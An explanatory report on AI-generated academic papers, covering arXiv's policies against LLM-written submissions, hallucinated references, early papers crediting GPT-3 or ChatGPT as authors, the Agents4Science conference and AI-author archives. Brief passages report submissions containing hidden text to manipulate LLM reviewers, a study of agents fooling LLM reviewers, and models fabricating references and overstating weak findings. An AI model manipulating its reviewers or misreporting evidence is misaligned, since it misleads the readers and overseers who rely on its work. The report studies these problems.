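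### How much careless text gets through

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well moderation worked before the ban. The team searched databases of published work for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references do not turn up because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases, so the team used the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinated. By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.39 percent of references on arXiv.

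The team, which included arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, also had access to 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected. The rate of hallucinated references in those manuscripts reached 2.2 percent, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Moderators evidently rejected many of the worst papers, although they did not audit reference lists. An estimated 78.8 percent of the hallucinated references still got through, because arXiv accepted most of the papers that contained them.

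Peer review did little better than moderation at catching hallucinated references. The team compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions and found that 85.3 percent of the hallucinated ones were still there. Referees may judge an argument better than moderators can, but few seem to look up the references.

The ban gives authors a new reason to look up their references. Richardson doubts that arXiv can enforce it widely, because thousands of papers a year may contain hallucinated references and staff must judge each case and answer appeals. If arXiv punishes only a few people, careless authors may reasonably take the risk. Zhao and his colleagues' method estimates how many references in a large collection are fake, but it cannot settle individual cases. A single reference that fails to match may just be badly formatted or missing from the databases,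 so someone still has to check it before the evidence is incontrovertible.

Dietterich's claim that nothing in such a paper can be trusted is too strong if taken literally. A fake reference shows that nobody checked that reference, but a theorem in the same paper could still be correct. Zhao and colleagues found that the increase in fake references came mainly from many papers with a small share of them, rather than from a few papers full of them. Still, a moderator has no quick way to tell which of these papers are otherwise sound, so refusing to spend more volunteer time on them is defensible.

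### Restricting reviews

arXiv had already tried to reduce AI-written submissions by restricting two types of paper. Under a notice of October 2025, *Attention Authors* (2025), its computer science section considers review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. arXiv said that LLMs had made papers without new results quick and easy to write, and that it was receiving hundreds of reviews a month, according to 404 Media. It called most of them little more than annotated bibliographies.

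Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written*, tested whether LLMs had written more of the reviews. They used an LLM to sort papers by title and abstract into reviews, which included position papers, and all other papers. They then applied two detectors. Alpha uses the adjectives in a group of papers to estimate how much of the group's text came from LLMs. Pangram, a commercial program, classifies papers one by one. On papers from 2020 to 2022, nearly all of them older than ChatGPT, Pangram produced no false positives. Alpha attributed 13.1 percent of the reviews to LLMs, so the researchers corrected its later estimates for this error.

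| Computer science papers on arXiv, 2025 | Reviews and position papers | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-generated, by corrected Alpha estimate | 28.2% | 18.9% |
| LLM-generated, by Pangram | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| Estimated number, by Pangram | 4,783 | 26,801 |

arXiv was right that reviews were more likely to be LLM-generated. But there were so many more papers of other kinds that they accounted for almost six times as many suspected LLM papers. The restriction also blocks unpublished reviews by people who wrote them themselves, and more than half of the 2025 reviews raised no alarm with Pangram. It affects some fields much more than others. Reviews and position papers made up 49 percent of the papers in Computers and Society, a field in which synthesis and argument are central, and 2 percent of those in computer vision.

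Elazar and Antoniak conclude that the policy makes little sense as a way to save moderators' time. They cannot quite show this from their data, because they had access only to papers that arXiv posted, and moderators also spend time on those they reject. The figures may also overstate how many papers an LLM wrote in full. When the researchers ran Pangram on the full text of papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it flagged only 58 percent. arXiv's complaint about annotated bibliographies would apply whether a person or an LLM wrote them.

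Some of these papers will go elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository has invited Stanford authors to post their reviews and position papers there and receive a permanent identifier immediately.

### Two submissions a month

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers per calendar month. It also allows each submitter at most three active submissions at a time. Writing for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explained that people could once produce papers only so fast, and moderators could restrain the few who went far beyond that practical limit. AI has put that limit in doubt. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets.

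Gault (2026) reported that, according to Dietterich, a fairly small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, which could delay other people's papers by days or weeks. A cap addresses this without requiring arXiv to decide whether an LLM wrote anything. Boboris called the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

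The cap covers all subject categories together and includes rejected papers, according to a summary by theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics forum user. It does not count papers that a coauthor submits, so Ruiz and Berg could post four joint papers a month by taking turns. telescoper (2026), who blogs about astronomy, expects large collaborations to do something similar. A researcher working alone could still post 24 papers a year.

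Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, about 4 percent more than in September. The cap may still have worked, curbing the most prolific submitters while others sent in more. But the increase suggests that the growth comes from more than a few people flooding the server, unless coauthors were already taking turns submitting to avoid the cap on a large scale.

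### Other servers

Preprints.org follows COPE's position and does not accept AI tools as authors. SocArXiv added an AI policy in March 2026, partly to reduce the volume of LLM-generated content and encourage honest disclosure, according to Price (2026). These aims can conflict, as they do at some journals, because a sociologist who admits that an LLM wrote most of a paper gives the moderators a reason to reject it. SocArXiv reduces the conflict a little by pointing such authors to aiXiv, a server that accepts LLM-produced work.

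Zhao and colleagues found that by August 2025, hallucinated references made up 0.21 percent of references on bioRxiv, which covers biology, and 1.91 percent on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. These figures are not a reliable way to rank the servers' moderation, because SSRN's fields may use LLMs more and the researchers obtained the references from each server in a different way.

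### What careful authors can hide

Suppose Ruiz posts a paper that an LLM produced from her short request. If she leaves in the LLM's note to insert the real numbers, arXiv can ban her. If she deletes the note, checks the references with a program and doesn't mention the LLM, she has broken the reporting rule but left no evidence of it. She may understand the analysis no better than before. The threat of a ban gets her to clean up the text, which spares readers some false citations, but she can still post the paper without checking the argument or disclosing the LLM's role.

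This gap will probably grow. Checking that a cited work exists is one of the easier tasks to automate, and newer LLMs invent fewer references. Zhao and colleagues point out that it is much harder to catch a real article cited for a claim it does not contain. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv's countermeasures have a "short useful lifetime" because AI tools improve and users adapt.

Programs such as Pangram might help moderators choose which papers to examine, but they cannot prove that an AI had a hidden role. Elazar and Antoniak acknowledge that current detectors cannot distinguish a paper an LLM wrote from one it helped with. An abstract that Pangram flags could come from Ruiz's paper, or from a researcher who did all the work and used an LLM only to improve the English.

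## Papers that listed a program or chatbot as an author

Some researchers have listed an AI system as an author on their papers. One mathematician was doing this in the 1980s, and several medical researchers tried it within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

### Shalosh B. Ekhad

Doron Zeilberger of Rutgers University has listed his computer as a coauthor since the late 1980s. He calls it Shalosh B. Ekhad, Hebrew for "three B one", after his first PC, an AT&T 3B1. In *Joe Gallian's Interview with Doron Zeilberger* (Gallian, 2007), he said that the machine has had many bodies but one soul, the software, which he copies to each new computer.

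Zeilberger writes programs that search for formulas and prove them. In an example from io9's *The software program who publishes papers in mathematics journals*, the program Ekhad was asked to evaluate a formula for the number of triangles with whole-number sides and a given perimeter. It did 37 calculations in under a second and returned "True". So few calculations can prove a formula about infinitely many triangles if a mathematician has already shown how many cases must be checked to prove any formula of that type.

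Zeilberger credits Ekhad "to make a statement that computers should get credit where credit is due", as io9 quotes him. He complained to Gallian that mathematicians often omit or grossly understate a computer's crucial contribution. He also said that people who know him don't take him too seriously, and cited a Talmudic rule about a disputed garment. If one person claims all of it and another claims half, the first gets three quarters, so anyone who wants half should claim the whole. He was defending his prediction that computers would transform mathematics, but he may have been using the same tactic when he listed Ekhad as an author.

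Some of what Zeilberger writes about Ekhad is plainly a joke. In *Opinion 80*, he calls it his "electronic servant" and prints indignant replies in its name to an April Fools' article that had quoted it (Zeilberger, 2007). By June 2026, in *Opinion 196*, he instead expected "silicon masters" to do all non-trivial mathematics very soon (Zeilberger, 2026).

Journals accepted Ekhad as an author. *Doron Zeilberger's Articles* lists a 2020 paper in *The Mathematical Intelligencer* by Ekhad, Zeilberger and Wadim Zudilin, and a 1997 paper in a leading combinatorics journal credits Ekhad and Tewodros Amdeberhan but not Zeilberger. The name is still used in *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), which solves a challenge "of Ekhad and Zeilberger" about Chomp, a game in which players take bites from a chocolate bar. Its abstract does not mention that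 Ekhad is a computer.

Mathematicians in the field know that Ekhad is not a person, though an outsider could easily think it is. The confusion probably does little harm. Zeilberger wrote the software and usually signs the paper himself, so an editor can ask him questions, and a sceptical reader can rerun the calculation.

### GPT-3 as first author

In *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers* (Nature, January 2023), Chris Stokel-Walker reported on four papers that credited an OpenAI language model as an author. The oldest was *Can GPT-3 write an academic paper on itself, with minimal human input?*, posted on the French preprint server HAL in June 2022. Its first author was GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Its other authors were Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who studies the use of AI in psychiatry at a Swedish hospital, and her adviser, Steinn Steingrimsson.

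In Scientific American's *We Asked GPT-3 to Write an Academic Paper about Itself*, Osmanovic Thunström describes asking GPT-3 for a 500-word academic thesis about itself, with references. The result impressed her enough to try a whole paper. She and her fellow researchers prompted GPT-3 for each section, allowed it at most three attempts at each, and did not edit the text or pick out the best parts. GPT-3 produced the paper in two hours. They credited it as an author because it had written the text and because she could find no earlier paper with GPT-3 as the main author.

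The journal's submission form required a last name, so Osmanovic Thunström typed "None" for GPT-3. The form also asked whether all authors consented to publication. She asked GPT-3, got "Yes" and ticked the box. An editor who saw only the tick would have taken it as a person's consent.

According to Osmanovic Thunström, GPT-3 generated the abstract's conclusion that "we" believe the benefits of letting GPT-3 write about itself outweigh the risks. She explains that the experiment was about whether GPT-3 could write a paper at all, and that accuracy was not the aim. The abstract therefore presents GPT-3's favourable assessment of itself as the view of a "we" that seems to include two scientists.

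Stokel-Walker reported that one journal rejected the paper and a second accepted it, with GPT-3 as an author, after Osmanovic Thunström rewrote it. Osmanovic Thunström and Steingrimsson described a different test in a 2023 article in a Springer Nature journal. They had GPT-3 choose a topic, the effects of sleep deprivation, and write and revise a review of it. They then asked it to approve the text and accept accountability, and it produced suitable answers. They concluded that GPT-3 had technically met all four ICMJE criteria, although its references were unreliable.

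That conclusion holds only if generating the words of a promise counts as making one. The researchers also tried ChatGPT, which declined authorship at the first prompt. A chatbot's "consent" evidently depends on how its developer trained it, so it is a poor basis for deciding who is an author.

The journal accepted the second article with GPT-3 in the byline, then asked the researchers to remove GPT-3's name because Springer Nature had since ruled out AI authors. They agreed after asking GPT-3, whose reply contained no objection. The published article still explains that GPT-3 supplied the body of the text, the experimental design and parts of the discussion. A reader arguably learns more about GPT-3's role from this explanation than from the byline alone.

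### ChatGPT on rapamycin

*Rapamycin in the context of Pascal's Wager* (Zhavoronkov, 2022) presents ChatGPT's case for taking rapamycin, a drug that suppresses the immune system and has extended the lives of laboratory animals. Some people hope it will do the same for humans. Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs the drug-discovery company Insilico Medicine, asked ChatGPT for an exhaustive account of why taking the drug might be better than not taking it, by analogy with Pascal's argument for believing in God. *Oncoscience* published the answer in December 2022 with a short introduction and discussion.

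The argument is weak. Pascal's wager works, if at all, because an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost, however unlikely the reward is. A few more years of life are a finite reward, so anyone deciding whether to take rapamycin needs to know how likely the benefits and harms are. ChatGPT gave no estimates of either. It first called the potential benefits significant and the drawbacks minimal, and two paragraphs later called the drawbacks significant and the benefits minimal. Zhavoronkov nevertheless describes this in his discussion as a correct summary of the pluses and minuses, though he warns readers in the abstract not to use the article as a guide to taking the drug.

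According to the note on author contributions, ChatGPT produced most of the article, and Zhavoronkov reviewed it and agreed with its arguments. When he asked ChatGPT about coauthorship, it gave several reasons why it should not be an author. He listed it anyway "to set a precedent", after checking with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who did not object. Osmanovic Thunström, by contrast, wrote that she could not in conscience have gone ahead if GPT-3 had answered no.

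He told Stokel-Walker that *Oncoscience* had peer-reviewed the paper at his request; the journal did not respond to *Nature*'s request for comment.

The journal's press office announced that Zhavoronkov had "used" ChatGPT (Oncoscience, 2022), describing it as a tool even though the byline credited it as an author. The article still includes the contribution note explaining the credit.

### An editorial on nursing education

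An editorial in the January 2023 issue of *Nurse Education in Practice*, on whether AI platforms would help or harm nursing students, listed ChatGPT as an author alongside Siobhan O'Connor of the University of Manchester. Stokel-Walker reported no explanation from O'Connor for the credit. Roger Watson, the journal's editor-in-chief, called it an oversight on his part and said that editorials go through a different system from research papers.

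O'Connor's correction, *Corrigendum to "Open artificial intelligence platforms in nursing education"* (2023), appeared online on 6 February. According to the text reproduced in iLovePhD's *Correction*, it removes ChatGPT from the author list because the chatbot does not qualify for authorship under the journal's rules, and instead acknowledges it for "a substantial contribution to the writing of the paper". O'Connor takes full responsibility for the content. The correction changes only who is responsible for the work, not ChatGPT's share of it, which fits the accountability argument well.

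On 19 March, six weeks after the correction appeared, iLovePhD, a blog for doctoral students, ran a post headed "Elsevier Breaks New Ground: ChatGPT Listed as a Journal Author". The blog had mistaken an editor's oversight for a decision by the publisher, and it later posted its own correction.

### The medical licensing preprint

Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, tested ChatGPT on 305 sample questions for the exams that doctors must pass to practise in the United States. The team asked the questions in three formats, and physicians marked the answers. The preprint, posted on the medical server medRxiv in December 2022, listed ChatGPT third of 12 authors.

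ChatGPT was credited as an author for its writing. Answering the questions made it the subject of the study, and a student who sat the same test would not have become an author. According to the preprint's contribution note, ChatGPT helped to write several sections. Tiffany Kung, the first author, told Medical Xpress (2023) that the team had treated it "much like a colleague", asking it to synthesise, simplify and offer counterpoints to drafts.

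The preprint gives ChatGPT's affiliation as OpenAI and declares no conflicts of interest. If an OpenAI employee had been third author of a paper praising an OpenAI product, readers would have expected a declaration. The preprint also overstated the result. It described ChatGPT as "comfortably within the passing range", which begins at about 60 percent, but that depended on leaving out answers the physicians had marked as indeterminate. With those included, ChatGPT scored below 60 percent on every exam and in every format.

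When Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023) published the study in *PLOS Digital Health* that February, the byline listed 11 people and no longer included ChatGPT. They also wrote, more cautiously, that ChatGPT "approaches" the passing range. The acknowledgments thank three people but do not mention ChatGPT, whereas in O'Connor's case its name was moved from the byline to the acknowledgments.

The preprint is still online with ChatGPT as an author. Richard Sever, a co-founder of medRxiv, told Stokel-Walker that only people should be listed, and compared the case to earlier ones in which researchers had credited pets and fictional characters. He considered the listing a failure of checking rather than of policy. Anyone who cites the preprint instead of the journal article repeats both the AI byline and the stronger claim.

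### Counting the later cases

A bibliometric search published in 2024 found 14 papers in databases such as Web of Science and Scopus that listed ChatGPT as an author, coauthor or group author. In four of them, ChatGPT's coauthor was the journal's editor or editor-in-chief, so at some journals the person who should have enforced the authorship rule broke it. Several of the 14 papers had dozens or hundreds of citations.

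Oxylabs, a company that sells tools for collecting web data, reported a larger count in *Meet ChatGPT, the Published Scholar* (2026). Its staff searched Google Scholar for 2022 to 2025 and cross-checked the results with ResearchGate, a site where researchers post their papers. More than 400 items seemed to have ChatGPT as an author. After checking each by hand, the staff kept 42, which had 1,952 citations in total. Roughly nine in ten of the initial results were therefore false, so counting AI authors from search results alone gives far too high a number.

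The two counts are closer than they look because only 19 of the 42 texts are peer-reviewed. The rest include preprints, conference papers and a book that its human author apparently self-published. Fifteen of the 42 come from one person, Manny Rayner, who works on AI tools for language learning and credits ChatGPT because it writes most of the text. Only one of those 15 passed peer review. The evidence suggests a small number of journal papers, mostly from the first year or so, followed by occasional texts outside journals.

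Even the checked list has errors. It includes O'Connor's editorial, with 697 citations, and describes ChatGPT as its coauthor. The PubMed record for O'Connor (2023), *Open artificial intelligence platforms in nursing education*, lists O'Connor as the only author, as it should after the correction. Without the editorial, Oxylabs' total falls by more than a third, to 1,255 citations, and 819 of those are for a single editorial on plagiarism in higher education. The list also includes the earlier HAL preprint, whose credited author was GPT-3. The *Oncoscience* paper does belong on the list.

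Oxylabs calculates that ChatGPT has an "m-index" of 2, which it associates with top scientists. The m-index divides a measure of well-cited papers by the years since the first one, so it can overstate the standing of anyone with a short career. The citations are also poor evidence that ChatGPT does good research, because most went to editorials about ChatGPT at a time when many people writing about AI in education needed sources to cite.

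Automatically generated profiles are less reliable. The Rankless profile *ChatGPT ChatGPT*, built from the open database OpenAlex, credits an author of that name with three papers and 529 citations, though the papers listed have almost no citations. It lists one of them, a Spanish editorial on gender and AI, under a journal about butterflies and moths. The editorial may credit ChatGPT, but the journal listed is almost certainly wrong.

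Both counts could also be too low, because they came from searches for the name ChatGPT. Those searches would miss an AI credited under another name, such as Rachel So or the "C. Opus" on a 2025 paper.

### Why the name persists

A publisher can correct an article on its own site but has no control over copies of its bibliographic record. Indexes import the title and author names when a paper appears, and reference managers take them from the indexes. A correction usually gets a separate record, so an index keeps the old byline unless it imports the original again. Reference lists in published papers do not change, and the one in Stokel-Walker's article still reads "O'Connor, S. & ChatGPT".

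The records for three of the early papers disagree about who wrote them:

| Paper | Record | Authors shown |
|---|---|---|
| O'Connor | PubMed, March 2026 | O'Connor |
| O'Connor | ScholarHub, September 2025 | O'Connor and "ChatGPT ChatGPT" |
| Kung and colleagues, preprint | medRxiv page | 11 people and ChatGPT |
| Kung and colleagues, preprint | medRxiv citation file | 11 people and a blank in third place |
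| Zhavoronkov | Synapse Social | "ChatGPT Generative Pre-trained Transformer" and Zhavoronkov |
| Zhavoronkov | A Mexican university library catalogue | Zhavoronkov |

Some of these differences are unrelated to policy. Databases expect a first and last name, which probably explains both "ChatGPT ChatGPT" and the blank in medRxiv's file. ScholarHub lists OpenAI's street address in San Francisco for O'Connor's supposed coauthor. By 2024, ORCID, a registry that gives researchers permanent identifiers, had two accounts under the name ChatGPT.

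Shortened author lists can make the AI more prominent than the people. As of September 2026, the entry *KUNG, Tiffany Hsiang* in an online bibliography of medical history credited the preprint to Kung, Cheatham, ChatGPT, Tseng "et al.", leaving out eight of the 11 human authors.

Removing ChatGPT's name everywhere might not leave readers better informed. PubMed's record of O'Connor's correction has no abstract, and its title does not mention ChatGPT. A reader who sees only PubMed will find one human author and a notice that the editorial was corrected, but no sign that a chatbot helped write it.

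## Conferences and scholarly profiles for AI authors

A few conferences and archives welcome AI authors. Agents4Science, a free online conference held on 22 October 2025, required every paper to have an AI agent as its first author. An AI agent is an LLM connected to tools or databases so that it can carry out tasks with many steps. The organisers, from Stanford University and the company Together AI, argued in *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* that bans on AI authors encourage researchers to hide what AI did. They wanted a low-risk place to study AI's work openly.

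Agents4Science's published rules required the AI to be the main contributor to a paper, "akin to a sole first author". People could suggest ideas, check results and give feedback, but the AI had to write the code, make the figures and draft the text. This ruled out papers that depended heavily on laboratory work by people. Authors could later submit the same paper to a journal, although nearly any journal would require them to remove the AI's name.

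### From 315 submissions to 48 papers

*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' own report, describes how they selected papers. They received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three LLMs then reviewed each of the remaining 253 and scored it from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4 went to human experts, who did not see the LLMs' reviews. The organisers used both sets of reviews to choose 48 papers.

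| LLM reviewer | Average score it gave | Average gap from the human expert's score, on the 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Gemini was much too generous by the human experts' standards. Its review of one paper used the words "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the authors had either not finished their experiments or reported only the good results. One generous reviewer could make a difference, because a paper with a 6 from Gemini and 3s from the other two would have reached the average of 4. Nobody knows how many good papers the LLMs rejected, because the human experts did not review the other 174.

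An automatic scan found two papers with text meant to manipulate the LLM reviewers, and the organisers accepted neither. One of the three best-paper awards went to a study of whether a research agent can fool LLM reviewers with unsound papers.

All 48 papers accepted by Agents4Science had an AI as first author, and about a quarter credited more than one model. Yet only four entries on the conference's public list of accepted papers seem to include an AI. Three of the names, "AI Agent", "Endocrine Agents" and "CHAC AI", fairly clearly refer to AIs, but the fourth, "Denario Astropilotai", could be mistaken for a person's name. Anyone who copied the authors from this list would usually leave out the first author, whereas indexes that copied O'Connor's editorial kept an AI author that the journal had removed.

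### How much the AI did

Authors had to say how much of the work AI had done, using four levels:

| Level | Who did the work |
|---|---|
| A | People did at least 95 percent |
| B | People did 50 to 95 percent |
| C | AI did 50 to 95 percent |
| D | AI did at least 95 percent |

They chose a level for each of four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the data, and writing. David Powers of Flinders University, who attended, said in Scimex's *First conference for entirely AI-authored research papers* (2025) that the share of submissions at level D rose from less than a third for the hypothesis to more than half for the writing.

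Submitters reported level D at all four stages, making the paper fully AI-driven, for 23.3 percent of submissions but only 14.9 percent of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better papers tended to involve people more. The evidence for that is thin, because the percentages correspond to roughly 59 submissions and seven accepted papers. At the conference's overall acceptance rate, about 11 of the 59 would have been accepted, about four more than were. AI did most of the work at every stage (level C or D) in 56.7 percent of submissions and 55.3 percent of accepted papers, so this broader measure shows almost no difference.

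The levels are also the authors' own estimates, and probably no one could check them. Suppose Ruiz suggests a question about nitrate in one sentence, and an LLM turns it into ten testable hypotheses. She could put her share of that stage at 5 percent if she counts words, or 90 percent if she thinks finding the question was the hard part. She also might not remember exactly who thought of what. *ACORN* (2026), a reporting checklist for research with AI coding agents, addresses the memory problem by having the agent draft the answers from its record of the project and the authors confirm them.

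In about 43 percent of submissions to the Agents4Science conference, authors reported that people had done most of the work in at least one stage. The conference wanted AI-led work and gave prizes for the best of it, so authors had a reason to overstate the AI's share. This makes their reports of a large human share easier to believe.

The levels can show roughly where researchers hand work over to AI, but not whether a person checked the result. An author who read every line and changed nothing would report level D for the writing, as would one who read none of it. Agents4Science's data page, *Paper Submissions*, also combines the levels into a total out of 12, which loses more information. If the stages count equally, a paper where AI supplied only the hypothesis gets the same total as one where AI did only the writing.

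### Doubtful references and inflated claims

The organisers used an automated system to search the web for the references in every complete submission. It flagged any reference for which it found no match, so some of the flagged references may be real. It flagged none in 111 papers, or about 44 percent, and at least one in each of the others. The human coauthors had every reason to be careful at a public experiment on the quality of AI research, but many of them evidently did not look up the references.

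Some human coauthors reported that the models presented findings as significant when the evidence was weak. At this conference the model was the first author and wrote most of the text, so readers depended on the human coauthors to notice exaggerated claims and tone them down. Other coauthors complained about faulty code and unoriginal ideas.

Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science* (2025) describes an error that a person caught. Min Min Fong, an economist, worked with AI on a study of San Francisco's decision to cut towing fees for low-income people. The AI kept giving the wrong date for the new rule, and Fong found the mistake by checking the original source. The study estimated the rule's effect partly by comparing the periods before and after it, so a wrong date could have spoiled the result. The study won one of the three best-paper awards.

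Risa Wechsler, a Stanford astrophysicist who reviewed some of the papers, told Science News that those she saw were technically correct but "neither interesting nor important". She warned that AI's technical skill can "mask poor scientific judgment". A program that checks for fake references will not detect this problem.

Several of the researchers who commented to Scimex objected to the whole idea. Daswin De Silva of La Trobe University thought such an exercise belonged inside a conference led by people, as an experiment or a demonstration. Under guidelines from New Zealand's Royal Society Te Apārangi, AI systems cannot be authors. Someone who helped write them told the Science Media Centre that the guidelines allow a conference like this if people understand it as an experiment, but not if it presents "actual substantive research".

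Agents4Science was partly an experiment and partly an ordinary conference. The organisers called it an experiment and published the submissions and reviews, which other researchers have since used. *Science or Slop?* (2026), for example, paired 247 of the submissions with human-authored papers to study poor-quality AI science. But the conference also gave awards and presented accepted papers as contributions to economics, biology and other fields.

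### Successors in 2026

The most direct successor to Agents4Science is the Conference for AI Scientists (CAISc), which the research group Lossfunk and the Indian university BITS Pilani organised for July 2026. CAISc 2026's *Conference For AI Scientists* names Agents4Science as the organisers' inspiration. One of the organisers, Dhruv Trehan, had a paper at Agents4Science.

CAISc 2026 relaxed the authorship rule. Its *Call For Papers* allowed papers whose primary author was an AI system, as well as papers in which people had done a significant part of the work with substantial AI support. Much ordinary research in 2026 would meet the second condition. Authors also had to specify where people had intervened, which is easier than estimating what percentage of the work people did.

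The conference had a separate track for problems whose solutions a program can verify, such as packing shapes into the smallest space. Readers need not trust whoever found such a result, so the author's name hardly matters. AI systems reviewed all other papers before human experts made the final evaluation, much as they did at Agents4Science.

Two other projects ask authors to submit more than a finished paper. Claw4S, from Stanford and Princeton, invited agents to submit workflows that other agents could run. The organisers of AutoResearch 2026 proposed a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, with a track for AI-authored papers. Authors on that track would have to supply the logs, code and prompts behind each paper.

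### Rachel So

Everyone at Agents4Science knew that AI had led the research. In Project Rachel, Monperrus and colleagues studied what happens when an AI author has a human-looking name. They chose "Rachel So" because it is an anagram of "e-scholar", and because they expected a name such as "Rachel AI-Generated" to put readers off.

The researchers produced the first papers with ScholarQA, a program that summarises research literature, and later ones with an agent built on the LLM Claude 4.5. The papers cover subjects such as ghost authorship and publishers' AI policies. They avoided medicine and the natural sciences, where errors could hurt someone.

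Journals and preprint servers would have refused the papers, so the researchers put them on an ordinary web server. Google Scholar indexed them because it searches public websites for documents that look like academic papers, based on features such as format and citations. The researchers also created a Google Scholar profile for Rachel So.

The number of papers is unclear. Monperrus and colleagues give 13 in one place and "fewer than 15" in another, but their table lists 16 titles. The latest version of their article cites all but one of these, "Scientific Discoveries by LLM Agents". The table covers March to November 2025, so the researchers may have added titles without updating the text. The table is probably more reliable.

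In August 2025 the journal *PeerJ Computer Science* invited Rachel So to review a paper, apparently without realising that So was an AI. The researchers declined. Ten days later, a bachelor's thesis from Luleå University of Technology cited So's work. On 10 November, Perplexity, an AI search engine, ranked one of So's papers first for "policy for AI-generated content in academic journals".

The search engine may simply have matched the title "Policy of Academic Journals Towards AI-generated Content", which has almost the same words as the query, though Monperrus and colleagues see the ranking as recognition that the work is uniquely valuable. One invitation and one citation by a student are weak evidence that scholars valued the papers, but better evidence that a name, a profile and some well-formatted PDFs can be enough for people to treat an author as a researcher.

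In the latest version of their article, the researchers themselves cite one of Rachel So's AI-generated papers to support the statement that many publishers now acknowledge AI in scientific writing. The reference lists "Rachel So" as the author and includes a permanent identifier containing "kth", the short name of Monperrus's university. A reader who saw only that reference could reasonably assume that someone at the university had compared the publishers' policies.

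### Whether readers should have been told

Only the papers and Project Rachel's own page, *Rachel So's Papers*, disclose that Rachel So is an AI. The thesis student and the *PeerJ* editor became part of an experiment without being asked, and the researchers had not told them before publishing.

The researchers have a reasonable defence. The papers were few and on low-risk subjects, and anyone who opened one could find the disclosure. The researchers broke no publisher's rule, and they argue that their contribution to citation pollution is negligible compared with that of citation cartels and predatory journals. They also say that an openly artificial name would have spoiled the measurement. Researchers sometimes withhold the truth from participants when knowing it would change their behaviour, but they are normally expected to explain afterwards.

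However, the researchers' reason for using a human-looking name counts against them. If they expected people to treat the papers differently on learning that an AI had written them, they knew that this information mattered to readers. They also cannot tell how much difference the name made, because they had only one profile. A second profile with similar papers and an openly artificial name could have provided a comparison. The harm so far is probably small, but once the researchers had recorded the citation and the invitation, they could have told the student and the editor that the author was an AI, with almost no disruption to the project.

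### An identifier for AI authors

Two of the three researchers, Vidal and Monperrus, have since proposed a way to make AI authors recognisable in databases. Their AI Contributor Identifier, described in *AICID* (2026), is modelled on ORCID, which covers only human researchers. A working prototype exists, and they want a nonprofit organisation to run the full registry.

Suppose Ruiz uses an AI agent called RiverBot. To register it, she would log in with her own ORCID identifier. The registry would issue a number for RiverBot and publish a record listing its name, the model and version it runs on, its registration date, its papers, and Ruiz as its human operator. When she submitted a paper, the journal would store RiverBot's number in the article's data and pass it on to registries such as Crossref. Google Scholar could then mark RiverBot as an AI, and an editor who suspected fabricated data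 would know to contact Ruiz.

The proposal doesn't require journals to accept AI authors. Vidal and Monperrus point out that a journal could use the number to reject RiverBot's papers automatically, and they write that the system would make disclosure enforceable without relying on authors to comply voluntarily. But automatic rejection would give Ruiz a good reason to leave the field empty, and the system would have no effect on an AI that nobody had registered or declared.

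The link between an AI author and a responsible person is only as reliable as ORCID's checks. People can confirm an ORCID account by email, and the registry has at times held accounts in ChatGPT's name. Even a genuine link shows only who operates the agent. The operator might never have read the paper, whereas a guarantor agrees to take responsibility for it.

The operator would also decide when an AI becomes a new author. If RiverBot published something embarrassing, Ruiz could register a replacement with a clean record. If RiverBot did well, she could switch to another model and keep the number, giving the new model a reputation it had not earned. Vidal and Monperrus suggest that operators might ask the agent itself whether it is still the same author. Its answer would be no more reliable than GPT-3's "Yes" when Osmanovic Thunström asked it for consent.

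Readers might not see the number either, because reference lists print authors' names and usually omit their identifiers. The thesis student would therefore have needed Google Scholar to display a warning beside the name.

### Archives for AI-written papers

An archive that takes only AI-written papers could avoid this problem, because a citation normally includes the name of the archive where a preprint appeared. Several archives now accept such papers. An overview on Monperrus's website, *preprint servers of AI generated papers*, lists ai.viXra, which opened in March 2025, and rxiVerse, which charges $19 for each new paper. The overview describes ai.viXra as open to AI-assisted research but not yet fully to AI authors.

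*aiXiv* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proposed an archive where AI agents would both write and review research, because journals are often reluctant to accept AI-generated work and human peer review is hard to scale. The archive was not yet running when the paper appeared, but by March 2026 SocArXiv was sending authors there. Its name differs from arXiv's by a single letter, so a hurried reader could easily miss that a paper comes from an archive for AI-generated work.

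AiraXiv is open to both human and AI authors. Agents can submit papers, read the reviews and post revised versions without a person using the website (Pan, Lu and colleagues, *AiraXiv*, 2026). An AI screens submissions for harmful content and other AI systems review them, but the reviews do not decide whether a paper appears. The archive encourages AI-written surveys and position papers, which arXiv's computer science section no longer accepts without peer review. Readers of an AI-written survey on AiraXiv may be able to check its selection of studies only against another AI's judgment.

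The archive also handled submissions for the first International Conference on AI Scientists in 2025. Three AI systems reviewed each paper and a human expert made the final decision. The conference accepted 26 of 82 AI-generated papers (31.7 percent) and 16 of 32 papers by people (50 percent). Pan and colleagues take the gap as evidence that AiraXiv filters for quality. The gap might instead reflect prejudice, if the experts knew which papers came from AI.

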